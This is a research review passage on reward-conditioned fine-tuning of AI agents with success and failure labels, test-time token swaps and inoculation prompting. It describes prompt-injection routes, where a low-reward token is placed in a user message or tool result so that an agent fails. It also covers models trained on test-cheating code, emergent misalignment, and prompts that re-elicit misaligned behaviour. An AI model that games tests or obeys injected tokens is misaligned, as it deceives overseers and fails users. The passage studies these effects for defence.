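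For a tool-using agent, a near miss would be a run with valid calls and one wrong argument, and an invalid solution would be a run that repeats the same call until it hits the step limit. Wang and colleagues removed HotpotQA runs that never gave an answer or whose answer shared no words with the reference. *ML-AutoResearch* provides some support for removing broken runs. About 35% of its runs were too long for the training limit, and leaving them out worked better than truncating them, even though it left fewer examples. That comparison used agent runs without reward labels.

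### Separating the label from the source

A developer can make the label mean "successful" instead of "written by the expert" by collecting successful and failed runs from the same model on the same tasks. The model attempts each task several times with the same tools and instructions, and the developer keeps equal numbers of successes and failures from every task that produced both. Within each of these tasks, the successful and failed runs have the same author and difficulty, and differ only in what the agent did.

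Getting both a success and a failure on the same task takes many attempts when the model is weak. If Qwen2.5-7B had the same 11.25% chance of success on every task, five attempts would produce both outcomes on 45% of tasks and 20 attempts on 91%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the hard ones need many more attempts. When Cheng and colleagues used a 1.5B model to write solutions, up to 256 attempts per problem gave at least two correct solutions for only 8,724 of 16,254 problems.

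Matched pairs therefore leave out the hardest tasks, as ordinary filtering does. Expert solutions could fill the gap if the prompt also included a mark for who produced each run. The model would then train on successes from both sources, with separate marks for outcome and author. Neither agent study tried this, and the author mark would also have to be in the prompt during deployment.

### Two labels or more

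Wang and colleagues tested a finer division of failures on HotpotQA, using different prompts for failures with an F1 (word-overlap) score above and below 0.4. With 500 successes, performance kept improving as they added failures, up to 1,000, whereas with a single failure label it had begun to fall.

Dividing only the failures into groups leaves the ideal high-reward policy unchanged, since the successful runs stay together. It also lets the model distinguish nearly correct runs from hopeless ones. Part of the benefit may come from correcting the labels. For example, "President Lincoln" fails an exact match with "Lincoln", but placing it in a group of better failures separates it from answers that are actually wrong.

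Pass-or-fail tool tasks have no F1 score, but developers could grade runs using the checker's individual checks. A run that made every required call but left the wrong final state could get a different label from one that missed several calls. Finer grades leave fewer examples for each label, and a run with most of its calls right may still do the most damage, for instance by deleting the wrong file. Neither agent study tested such grades.

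### The form and position of the label

The choice between ordinary words and a new special token probably matters little, because swapping "correct" and "incorrect" or replacing them with random strings worked about as well in Wang and colleagues' tests. No experiment has compared the two options on the same agent data. A new token has no meaning before fine-tuning, so the model has to learn it entirely from the labelled runs. But users are unlikely to type it by accident, whereas they could easily ask for a correct solution.

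The label's position is also untested, since neither agent study compared a single label after the first user message with one before every agent turn. Repeating the label adds no information when the whole run has one outcome, but it might help in a long run, where thousands of words of tool results can separate the agent's next call from the original label. A developer who trains with repeated labels would also have to insert one before every agent turn in deployment, so that the prompts match the training data.

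Frans and colleagues left the label out of some training examples to make guidance possible, but neither agent study did. If an agent's training data has three failures for every success, omitting labels at random teaches the model to imitate that whole mixture when no label is given. A user who forgets the label then asks for behaviour that is three-quarters failure.

The developer could instead omit the label only from successes, which would make good behaviour the default. But the model would then behave almost the same with no label as with the high-reward label, leaving little difference for guidance to amplify. The choice depends on whether the developer plans to use guidance or mainly wants protection against a missing label.

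### When the checker is wrong

Suppose an agent truly succeeds on a share q of its runs. The checker wrongly passes a share f of the failures and wrongly fails a share m of the successes. The proportion of bad runs under the high-reward label is then

(1 − q)f / [(1 − q)f + q(1 − m)]

When failures are common, even a small false-pass rate f puts many failures among the runs labelled as successes. If 1,000 of 5,000 runs pass and the checker passes 5% of failures but never rejects a success, about 210 of the 1,000 are really failures. If the checker instead rejects 5% of successes but never passes a failure, only about 53 of the 4,000 runs labelled as failures are really successes. Wrong passes also do more harm than wrong rejections because they change what the agent learns to do in deployment.

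Random labelling errors make the high-reward behaviour somewhat worse, while systematic ones can give the agent a specific bad habit. For example, if the labels came from BFCL's checker, runs that stop to ask permission before deleting a file would get the low-reward token, and the agent would learn not to ask.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) tested ways to filter training data for agents that fine-tune other models. An agent trained on runs selected only by outcome had at least one successful training run in 10 of 12 settings. Agents trained on runs filtered by behaviour, with or without the outcome filter, did so in all 12. The difference is small, but it suggests that checking how a run succeeded can be worthwhile.

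Methods that lower the probability of failed runs can badly damage a model if good runs are labelled as failures. When Di and colleagues stopped requiring that their "wrong" solutions actually be wrong, average accuracy on five maths tests fell from 34.53 to 26.99, below the model's 33.28 before training. Reward-conditioned fine-tuning should be less sensitive to this error, because the model still learns to produce the good run, though under the wrong reward token.

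Having a second model check each label can be cheap. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gave failed runs new goals that they had actually achieved, and used language models to check that each run met its new goal. Requiring two different models to verify each run, along with weighting failures by severity, reduced wrong labels from 5.9% to 2.9%. Processing 3,000 runs cost $2.98. Judging whether a run met its original goal may be harder, so the error rate might not be the same for that task.

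### A budget for 1,000 successes and 4,000 failures

A developer with these 5,000 runs should check the ones marked as successes first, since runs that wrongly passed do the most harm. Reading 100 of these successes at random would estimate the share that wrongly passed to within about 8 percentage points if that share is near 20%. If the share is high, fixing the checker is a better use of time than tuning the number of failures.

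The next step is to remove broken failures, such as runs that loop endlessly, contain unreadable calls or were cut off before the end. Suppose this leaves 3,000 failures. If the successes came from an expert and the failures from the agent, the developer should also collect some of the agent's successes or some of the expert's failures. The evidence for removing broken runs is fairly consistent but mostly indirect. The case for mixing the sources is theoretical.

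With batches of 64, five training runs would show whether the failures and labels are worth keeping:

| Training data | Passes | Times the model sees each success | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 successes | 3 | 3 | 47 |
| 1,000 successes | 12 | 12 | 188 |
| 1,000 successes and 1,000 failures, labelled | 6 | 6 | 188 |
| 1,000 successes and 3,000 failures, labelled | 3 | 3 | 188 |
| 1,000 successes and 3,000 failures, unlabelled | 3 | 3 | 188 |

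The last four rows use the same number of updates, so extra training can't explain the differences between them. If the second row performs best, the developer can discard the failures. The budget includes both 1,000 and 3,000 failures because Wang and colleagues' maths results suggest using all 3,000, while their HotpotQA results suggest that even 1,000 may be too many.

With 200 separate test tasks for each agent, the margin of error on a difference in success rates can reach 10 percentage points. Labels added only 1 to 2.5 points in Wang and colleagues' main maths comparisons, so a test of this size could easily miss their effect, and even more easily the effect of moving the label or rewording it.

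For those smaller choices, a reasonable guess is the simplest setting, with one pass-or-fail label, in ordinary words or a special token, at the end of the first user message. The developer could start with λ = 1 and include the label in every example unless guidance is planned. Dividing failures more finely is worth trying if the checker already gives a reliable partial score.

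## What happens when the token is changed at test time

The most direct way to find out whether an agent uses its reward token is to run the same trained model on the same tasks with the high-reward token, with the low-reward token and with no token. No published study of a tool-using agent appears to include this test. Zhong and colleagues report results only with the high-reward token, and Wang and colleagues asked their finished agents only for correct solutions. The closest evidence comes from models that solve maths problems and write code without tools. In these models, changing the label can shift accuracy by more than 50 points, mostly by lowering it.

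### What the three scores mean

Let S be the success rate under each prompt. The token gap then splits into two parts:

S_high − S_low = (S_high − S_none) + (S_none − S_low)

The first part is the gain from asking for success, and the second is the loss from asking for failure. In the earlier example with two search calls, the ideal agent's gap of 32 points is a gain of 20 plus a loss of 12. Only the gain is useful in deployment. The loss matters more for inoculation prompting, which trains a bad behaviour under a label so that the model won't show it when the label is absent.

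Without a token, the model has to infer from the history which kind of run it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write out this inference for a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. For reward tokens, the same identity is

P(a | h) = P(high | h) × P(a | h, high) + P(low | h) × P(a | h, low)

After a few clumsy tool calls, an agent's history resembles a failed run, so the agent becomes more likely to continue like one. The high-reward token marks the run as successful, so those calls are no longer evidence that it will fail. The token should therefore help most when the training data contain many failures, and hardly at all when they contain few.

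The identity assumes that the model also trained on some examples without a token. Otherwise, a low score could simply reflect an unfamiliar prompt.

Judging whether the failed runs were worth keeping still requires a comparison with filtered fine-tuning, as these made-up success rates, in percent, show:

| High | None | Low | Filtered fine-tuning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 59 | 58 | 50 | The failures or the extra training helped, and the model ignores the token |
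| 50 | 49 | 10 | 50 | The model fails on request but is otherwise no better |
| 50 | 35 | 20 | 50 | The token only undoes the harm from imitating failures |
| 60 | 45 | 30 | 50 | The token works, and the labelled failures were worth keeping |

The widest gap, 40 points, belongs to a model that gained nothing from its failures.

### A model that fails on request

A real model comes close to the second row. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-7B answer each maths problem eight times. They kept the problems it got both right and wrong, and took one right and one wrong answer for each. They had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, write feedback on every answer, then fine-tuned Qwen to produce each answer from the problem and its feedback.

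The same model produced both kinds of answer to the same problems, so the feedback couldn't simply reflect who wrote an answer or how hard the problem was. The agent studies lacked this matched design.

After training, they changed the feedback in the prompt and tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 problems. They also put the same feedback in prompts for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard chat version, which hadn't had this training:

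| Feedback in the prompt | Accuracy | Answers containing code | Average length | Accuracy of the chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely positive | 68.5% | 22.7% | 605 | 76.2% |
| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 722 | 77.5% |
| Correct, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 659 | 76.6% |
| Entirely negative | 17.1% | 55.6% | 1,442 | 77.4% |

The fine-tuned model scored 68.5% with positive feedback and 17.1% with negative feedback, a gap of 51.4 points. The model scored 63.8% before fine-tuning, so positive feedback raised accuracy by 4.7 points and negative feedback lowered it by 46.7. If we treat the 63.8% and 68.5% scores as coming from separate sets of problems, the margin of error on the 4.7-point gain is about 6 points. Filtered fine-tuning scored 69.2%. It was also slightly ahead of reward-conditioned fine-tuning on the average of five maths benchmarks (30.4 against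 28.8) and on general reasoning (44.6 against 43.5).

Luo and colleagues conclude that wrong answers in the training data don't limit accuracy under positive feedback. Their results support that, but provide no evidence that the wrong answers raised accuracy.

The lopsided gap is unsurprising, because a model can fail by writing nonsense but has to find the answer to succeed. If the feedback were always accurate, the ideal policy under positive feedback would solve every problem that the original model ever solves, because a complete answer is either right or wrong. To follow that policy, a real model would have to predict early on which line of reasoning will work. The negative feedback in this test described the answer as incoherent, incomplete and unfocused, and the model's answers more than doubled in length. Much of the drop may therefore come from incoherence, so it is weak evidence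 of whether the model learned to recognise mathematical mistakes.

The chat version's accuracy varied by only 1.3 points and was slightly higher with negative feedback than with positive. The words alone therefore had little effect on a model that hadn't trained on them. The base model used for fine-tuning would have been a better control.

Accuracy was almost 15 points lower with feedback that described the answer as correct but mentioned superfluous code than with entirely positive feedback. A label that describes style as well as outcome can make the model follow the style at the expense of the outcome.

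Control over the output was still useful for collecting new data. Luo and colleagues sampled new answers conditioned on positive feedback, had GPT-5-nano write fresh feedback on those answers, and trained on the result. Repeating this raised the maths average from 28.8 to 38.7, about the same as GRPO's 38.4. Feedback that praised conciseness made the answers shorter and shorter, and training became unstable.

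### Five labels on one model

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a single model with each label it had seen in training and with no label, using documents rather than attempts at tasks as training data. A language model rated each document from 1 to 5 for overall quality, based on its style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency. They put the matching label, from low to high, before the document as ordinary text. They then trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on 95 billion tokens, on roughly 106 billion more. Only certain maths and code documents had labels, and these made up about 22% of the new tokens.

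The table shows the finished model's scores on two maths benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH) and two coding benchmarks (HumanEval and MBPP). The average also includes four tests of general knowledge and reading:

| Label | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 46.8 |
| Low | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| Medium-low | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 50.4 |
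| Medium | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| Medium-high | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 53.1 |
| High | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.7 |

On average, scores with the high label were 5.1 points above those with the low label and 4.9 above those with no label. Nearly all of the gap between high and low came from the high label raising scores, not the low label lowering them, which is the opposite of Luo and colleagues' result. On the four general tests, changing the label moved scores by less than 2.5 points.

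The average scores with the low label and with no label are almost identical, but only because large differences on individual benchmarks cancel out. Compared with no label, the low label lowered the GSM8K score by 9.7 points and raised the MBPP score by 9.4. Cui and colleagues take the low label's poor average as evidence that the model had linked the labels to quality. The GSM8K results fit that explanation, but the MBPP results don't, since every label helped there and the high label helped least.

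One possible reason is that only maths and code documents had labels, so any label, even a low one, would signal that maths or code was coming. Comparing only the high label with no label would have shown a 7.3-point gain on MBPP that looked like an effect of quality, but the low-label result shows that this explanation is wrong.

The same problem could arise with an agent. If developers labelled only the runs from one set of tools, a reward token would also indicate which tools to expect.

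### Giving the baseline the same choice of prompts

Trying six prompts and reporting the best one can raise a score even if the labels mean nothing. To control for this, Cui and colleagues trained a baseline on the same documents without labels, then selected its best prompt from the same six options (five labels and no label). The baseline averaged 46.8, the same as the labelled model without a label. Training with labels therefore raised the average score only when the test prompt also included a label, and the best label added 6.3 points.

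For documents, this baseline is the equivalent of unlabelled mixing. The gain is larger than the 1 to 2.5 points that labels added in Wang and colleagues' maths comparisons, but it comes from a much longer training run on much more varied material.

A further experiment shows why the baseline needs the same choice. Cui and colleagues replaced the five labels with short written critiques, such as a sentence praising a document's accuracy and expertise. They gave the baseline 50 possible critiques to put in the prompt. It had never trained on critiques, but its average rose from 46.8 to 49.6, with gains of about 9 points on both MATH and HumanEval. The model trained on critiques scored 55.7, which was 6.1 points above the baseline with a critique and 8.9 above the baseline without one.

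The comparison still favours the labelled model a little. Cui and colleagues compared prompts on the same benchmarks they used for the final scores, and a model whose scores vary more between prompts gains more from having the best one chosen. Choosing the prompt on separate validation questions would avoid this. A user who asked for the highest quality would have got a score of 51.7, which is 4.9 points above the baseline.

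### When the top label is not the best

In another experiment, Cui and colleagues trained one copy of the model on labelled maths and another on labelled code. The best label was different for nearly every benchmark:

| Benchmark | No label | Low | High | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.2 | 28.7 | 49.4 | 52.1 (medium) |
| MATH | 35.2 | 34.4 | 48.5 | 49.0 (medium-high) |
| HumanEval | 37.5 | 38.5 | 36.0 | 44.8 (medium-low) |
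| MBPP | 40.1 | 58.5 | 50.3 | 60.6 (medium-low) |

The gap between high and low was about 21 points on GSM8K and 14 on MATH, but it was negative on both coding benchmarks. HumanEval's gap of −2.5 points means little because the benchmark has only 164 problems, but MBPP's was −8.2. However, the coding scores may not all come from the same stage of training. They almost exactly match the pass rates in an accompanying error analysis, which takes each label's results from the stage where that label did best.

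The error analysis suggests that the high label did badly because it steered the model toward qualities that didn't help programs pass the tests. The rating scheme was meant for prose, and only about 3.5% of the code documents got the top rating. On MBPP, programs written under the high label averaged 1,474 characters, compared with 915 under medium-low. The high label also led the model to import libraries that the test system didn't have, which caused 11.7% of its programs to fail, compared with 4.1% under medium-low.

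An agent's reward token should be less prone to this if the same checker labels the training runs and scores the test. The problem returns in deployment, where users may want something the checker ignored, such as the agent asking permission before it deletes a file.

Rare top labels are a known problem in return conditioning, where designers can set the target anywhere in a range of returns. When Chen and colleagues varied the target for Decision Transformer, the return it achieved generally rose with the return they requested. Above the best return in the data, the model has no examples to imitate, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies because coverage is zero. The model may extrapolate, or its behaviour may collapse. An agent with two tokens can't be asked for more than success, but asking for success on a kind of task where no training run succeeded also takes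 it outside the data.

Earlier work on text generation mostly reports results with the most favourable token. Lu and colleagues evaluated Quark with its highest reward token, and Korbak and colleagues sampled text after the "good" token. Those scores measure performance with the best label, but not how much that performance depends on the label.

### A label that changed function names

The MBPP scores above come from a modified test, because the original one gave the opposite result. In the original, the labels seemed to badly hurt the programming of the model from the five-label experiment, which scored 49.6 without a label, 21.8 with the "high" label and 12.5 with "medium-high".

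The labels changed the names the model gave to functions. MBPP's tests call each function by a fixed name, such as `find_Volume`, but with a label the model often chose a more descriptive one, such as `calculate_triangular_prism_volume`. It used the wrong name in 58.3% of its programs with the high label and 3.9% without a label. Among programs with the right name, 53.9% passed with the high label and 50.3% without a label.

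Cui and colleagues then put the first line of the function in the prompt, which fixed the name. The score without a label rose slightly to 52.1, while the score with the high label jumped to 59.4. The high label now raised the same model's score by 7 points, after lowering it by 28 before the change.

Tool calls have the same weakness, since a call with the wrong tool or argument name fails even if the reasoning behind it is sound. The tool definitions in an agent's prompt should prevent many of these errors, but anyone who changes the agent's token should still count invalid calls separately from valid calls that did the wrong thing, so that a change in format isn't mistaken for a change in ability.

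### After supervised fine-tuning

The five-label results come from training on documents. Cui and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers train agents. They put the label in the system message and excluded it from the loss, so the model read the label but didn't learn to predict it.

On three sets of fine-tuning data, the average rose from 36.5 to 37.7, from 49.2 to 50.0 and from 43.7 to 45.4. When the judge compared examples in pairs instead of rating them one at a time, the third average rose to 46.1. The gains ranged from 0.8 to 2.4 points, compared with a gain of 6.3 points before fine-tuning.

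Even these gains may come partly or entirely from an earlier training stage rather than from labels in the fine-tuning data. The models fine-tuned with labels started from the checkpoint that had been trained on labelled documents, while the baseline started from one that hadn't.

Cui and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to earlier filtering, which had made the data more uniform. Successful and failed agent runs differ much more clearly in quality, so by this reasoning labels should help an agent more. However, they don't report scores under each label after fine-tuning, so the token gap at this stage is unknown.

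They also tested whether discarding weaker documents would be enough. Training only on top-rated maths documents eventually lowered scores, probably because the model overfit the small set. When they added the next one or two quality levels, with every document labelled, scores kept rising with more computation. This supports keeping mediocre examples when good ones are scarce, but they didn't test adding the two lowest levels, which are the closest equivalent to failed runs.

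### A test for a tool-using agent

To run the test on an agent, a developer would omit the token from perhaps a tenth of the training examples, so that the agent has seen prompts without one. The test tasks should share no scenarios with the training tasks. The agent would attempt each test task with the high-reward token, the low-reward token and no token, using the same tools and sampling settings. Agents trained by filtered fine-tuning and by unlabelled mixing would attempt the same tasks with the same three prompts, as Cui and colleagues' baseline did.

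Because the agent attempts the same tasks each time, the number of tasks needed depends on how often the result changes with the token. Let D be the share of tasks that the agent solves under one token but not the other, and δ the true difference in success rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

n = 7.85 × (D − δ²) / δ²

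tasks. This gives:

| Tasks where the result changes | Tasks needed for a 5-point difference | Tasks needed for a 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 70 |
| 20% | 620 | 150 |
| 30% | 930 | 230 |
| 50% | 1,560 | 380 |

The last row is roughly what to expect if the agent has about an even chance on every task and the runs are independent. Zhong and colleagues' test set has only 80 tasks. If results change on 20% of them, the smallest difference the test could reliably detect is about 13 points. Eighty tasks are therefore enough to find a gap like Luo and colleagues', but too few to find the small gains that labels have usually brought.

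BFCL's multi-turn section has only 800 tasks, so using 620 for testing would leave too few for training. Results on related versions of a scenario also aren't independent. Making four attempts at each task per token can reduce the requirement from 1,560 tasks to about 390, if the agent has about a 50% chance of success on every task and the token has the same effect on each. The total number of runs stays the same, and more tasks are needed if the effect varies between tasks.

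All three scores come from one model, so differences between training runs can't cause a gap between them, as they could if the developer compared separately trained agents. The developer would still need to repeat the test on several trained models to conclude that the training method reliably produces a gap.

To check whether the token keeps affecting the agent over a long run, the developer could also replay the first few calls of a recorded run, then let the agent continue under each token. If changing the token changes the agent's first calls in a new run but not its calls after the replayed ones, the agent is following the history rather than the token.

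### Who can write the token

An attacker could also use a working token. Zhong and colleagues put theirs at the end of the first user message, so a user could add a low-reward token to a request. A web page or file that the agent reads could also contain one. Ordinary agents can fail too, but a reward-conditioned agent has been trained to fail in response to a particular piece of text. No experiment has tested whether a token inside a tool result would work, and it might not, because the agent has only seen tokens in another position.

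If the label is a special token, the software can be set not to create it from text written by users or tools. Plain-word labels are harder to block because an attacker can rephrase them. Written feedback is even easier to abuse. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained to condition on critiques may follow them indiscriminately, even when they are wrong.

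Castillo and colleagues removed the label from the text. Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, has a separate network that reads control signals and passes them to the part that writes text. Information doesn't flow back, so the conversation can't alter a signal the developer has set. The signals describe the content of the upcoming text using 844 features that the model learned to follow during pretraining.

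To test this channel, they steered models towards a concept and then added text to the user's request that was meant to remove it. In one attack, a language model repeatedly rewrote the added text to make it more effective. These are the shares of the original steering that survived:

| Model | Where the control signal was | Steering that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | Separate channel | 92% |
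| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow an instruction | Prompt | 85% |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned to follow a list of labels | Prompt | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Prompt | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Prompt | 19% |

The Pythia model with a list of labels is the closest to a reward-conditioned agent. It resisted attack much better than the ordinary chat models, so training on labels gives some protection even when the labels are in the prompt. A second attacker, trained by reinforcement learning to write the added text, defeated this model on 11 of 33 concepts, compared with 2 of 37 for the separate channel.

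These models differ in more than the position of the signal, so Castillo and colleagues also trained two models of about 400 million parameters with the same data and recipe, and gave only one of them the channel. On a scale from 0 to 2, the concept scored at least 1.25 after every attack on the input of the model with the channel, and at most 0.83 after attacks on the input of the model without it.

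The channel is not secure against someone who can change the model's internal values, and such attacks removed most of the steering. It may also be vulnerable when the developer leaves a signal unset, because the model then predicts its own signals from the text so far, and an attacker could try to influence those predictions through the text. A developer who used the channel for a reward signal would need to set that signal explicitly throughout the run.

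None of these tests involved tools or a signal for success, and steering a model towards a topic is easier than steering it towards a correct answer. The channel also takes a lot of computation, because it has to be there from the start of pretraining. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repeating any would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself. They mention another researcher's design that needs less computation and adds a dedicated route for the system prompt to an already pretrained model.

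## Bad behaviour trained under a label and tested without it

Training on failed runs trains an agent to copy files it should have moved and to stop before the work is done. Its developer hopes it will do these things only when given the low-reward token. But in Wang and colleagues' maths experiment, the model also made some faulty calculator calls when the prompt asked for a correct solution. If the failed runs included worse behaviour than faulty calls, this would be a safety problem.

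The most relevant evidence comes from inoculation prompting, a method for fine-tuning on data that mix wanted and unwanted behaviour. The developer edits the training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour, fine-tunes as usual, and leaves that instruction out at test time.

### Experiments with inoculation prompts

Two groups introduced the method independently in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on GSM8K maths questions with answers rewritten in capitalised Spanish, and the model learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. In a second test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When none of the training prompts included the instruction, the fine-tuned model used Spanish about 60%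 of the time. When only the Spanish examples included it, the model reliably answered in French. This test is closer to reward-conditioned fine-tuning, because the instruction serves as a label that separates the two kinds of example.

They also tried the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow data, such as code with hidden security flaws, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect on three datasets. Two control prompts did not help on the insecure code. One resembled a working prompt but didn't mention the flaws, and the other was an arbitrary string of characters.

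Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2-7B on Python solutions that cheated by returning the value the visible test expected. The training prompts included an instruction to cheat, such as a request for code that works only on the provided test case. Under a normal prompt, the trained model cheated less than a model trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, it also solved more problems correctly than before training, although every training example was a cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write C#, were much less effective. The method also reduced toxic replies, agreement with users' wrong answers and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

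Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning for its production models. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment in that setting.

Later experiments measured rates of bad behaviour with and without the training prompt. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of bad advice under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* covers three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples, under the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

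| Experiment | Behaviour measured | Trained without the prompt | Inoculated, prompt absent | Inoculated, prompt present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | Misaligned answers | – | 1.2% | 48.1% |
| *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* | Misaligned answers | 6.6–7.3% | 0.2–0.3% | – |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Claims to be Hitler | 31% | 0–1% in 7 of 10 models | Nearly 100% |
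| Dubiński and colleagues | Misaligned answers | 11% | 6% | 13% |

The 48.1% doesn't measure only what the model learned from the bad advice, because the prompt openly asks for malice and a model without that training might partly comply. The roleplaying prompt doesn't mention Hitler, so the Hitler persona must have come from the training. After inoculation, the persona appeared mostly when that prompt was present.

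### Why the default changes less

Bad advice is surprising from a helpful assistant but not from one told to be malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that putting this instruction in the prompt makes the training examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

Wichers and colleagues turn this into a rough formula:

change in default behaviour = k × (level in the training data − level the prompt produces before training)

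Here k is the share of the learned change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose a model normally cheats on 5% of problems, an instruction to cheat raises this to 80%, and training under the instruction raises it to 100%, a learned change of 20 points. If all of it carries over (k = 1), the model will cheat 25% of the time by default. If an arbitrary token replaces the instruction, the starting rate stays at 5%, so the learned change is 95 points, and with k = 1 the model will always cheat, even without the token. Default cheating then stays low only if k is small, meaning that the model ties the behaviour to the token.

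The formula has some support. In four of five settings, prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to inoculate better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the Qwen2-7B coding test, no prompt produced any cheating before training, yet prompts about cheating still worked better than unrelated ones. A prompt's meaning can therefore matter even when the prompt has no visible effect before training.

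### A token that means nothing before training

A new special token such as low_reward carries no information at first about the behaviour it labels. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of such a token in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They invented a tag for a "quarantine" mode and fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model to give risky advice when the system prompt contained the tag. Before this fine-tuning, one version of the model was trained on about 300 million tokens of documents describing AI systems that misbehave only in this mode.

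Without those documents, the tag gave no protection. The model gave risky advice 49% of the time when tested without the tag, and its average misalignment rate on other tests was 41%. With the documents, the rates fell to 21% and 17%. Documents about harmless quarantine modes, such as one in which the AI relates everything to baking, reduced the rates less. The model without the documents processed the tag as several existing pieces of text, so this comparison wasn't quite a test of a blank token.

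These results may not count against low_reward, because every risky-advice example carried the tag, whereas reward-conditioned fine-tuning also shows the model successful runs under a different token. Two of Tan and colleagues' experiments suggest that this contrast matters. Their arbitrary string gave no protection when all the training examples were insecure code with the string. But when they put it on 6,000 insecure examples and added 6,000 secure examples without it, the model gave misaligned answers when the string was present and aligned ones otherwise.

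The secure examples alone, without the label, may have kept the model's default behaviour aligned. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, without labels. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard prompts. The rate was 25% when the system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, because the model had learned to associate the format of the insecure examples with bad behaviour.

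Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues tested the contrast more directly in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They paired training examples that showed an unwanted trait with an inoculation prompt, and clean examples with other prompts. In five settings, only 5% of the distinct examples were clean, but these were repeated until they made up a quarter of the training set. The trait then appeared under ordinary prompts about as rarely as in models trained only on clean data. Without the repetition, giving every clean example the same neutral prompt modestly reduced how often the trait appeared under ordinary prompts, and varying the prompts reduced it further. Zhong and colleagues used the same high-reward token for every success, which resembles the less effective method of giving every clean example the same prompt.

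In another experiment, the inoculation prompt on the bad examples also included a password, while the clean examples had a wrong password or none. A reserved token with no prior meaning worked about as well as a rare word as the password. The inoculation prompt still described the bad behaviour, so the token wasn't solely responsible for the effect, but the model did learn to use it as a switch for that behaviour.

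A token can also acquire a meaning during training. Tan and colleagues taught a model to write in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice", then used these sentences as inoculation prompts. "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than an instruction to use capitals. Similarly, low_reward might start to account for failures after the model has seen enough of them, but it would offer less protection on the first examples.

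An arbitrary token can probably confine bad behaviour to prompts that contain it, if the training set also includes enough good behaviour under other prompts. The high-reward prompt should be the best protected, because the model trains on successes under it. Protection is less certain for a prompt with no token, unless some of the training successes also appear without one.

### Behaviour that returns under other prompts

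The boundary can leak even when the exact label is absent. O'Brien and colleagues tested their better-protected model with ordinary words that resembled the tag's meaning:

| System prompt at test time | Risky advice | Misalignment on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| You are an AI assistant | 21% | 17% |
| The same, "in sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| The same, "in simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| The same, "in quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

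Before the model was trained on risky advice, each of the four prompts gave a rate of 0% or 2%. The word "quarantine" alone undid the protection against risky advice.

Instructions against the behaviour can also bring it back. In Dubiński and colleagues' persona experiment, models told "Never adopt any unexpected characters" claimed to be Hitler in a substantial share of their answers. Results varied widely between training runs. When told "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never made the claim, while others made it 90% of the time. After training with a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the test prompt's wording was very similar to it.

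To find what the effective prompts have in common, Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal state just before it answered with its average state on the inoculated training examples. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between these states had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how much misalignment a prompt brought back, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the prompts' text. When the hidden habit was writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 and −0.24. Searching for phrases that look like the label could therefore miss some triggers.

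An agent trained on failures will often read text that resembles a failure label, such as error messages, low test scores and complaints from users. It is an open question whether any of this text can act as a low-reward token, but a developer could test this by inserting such text into otherwise normal runs.

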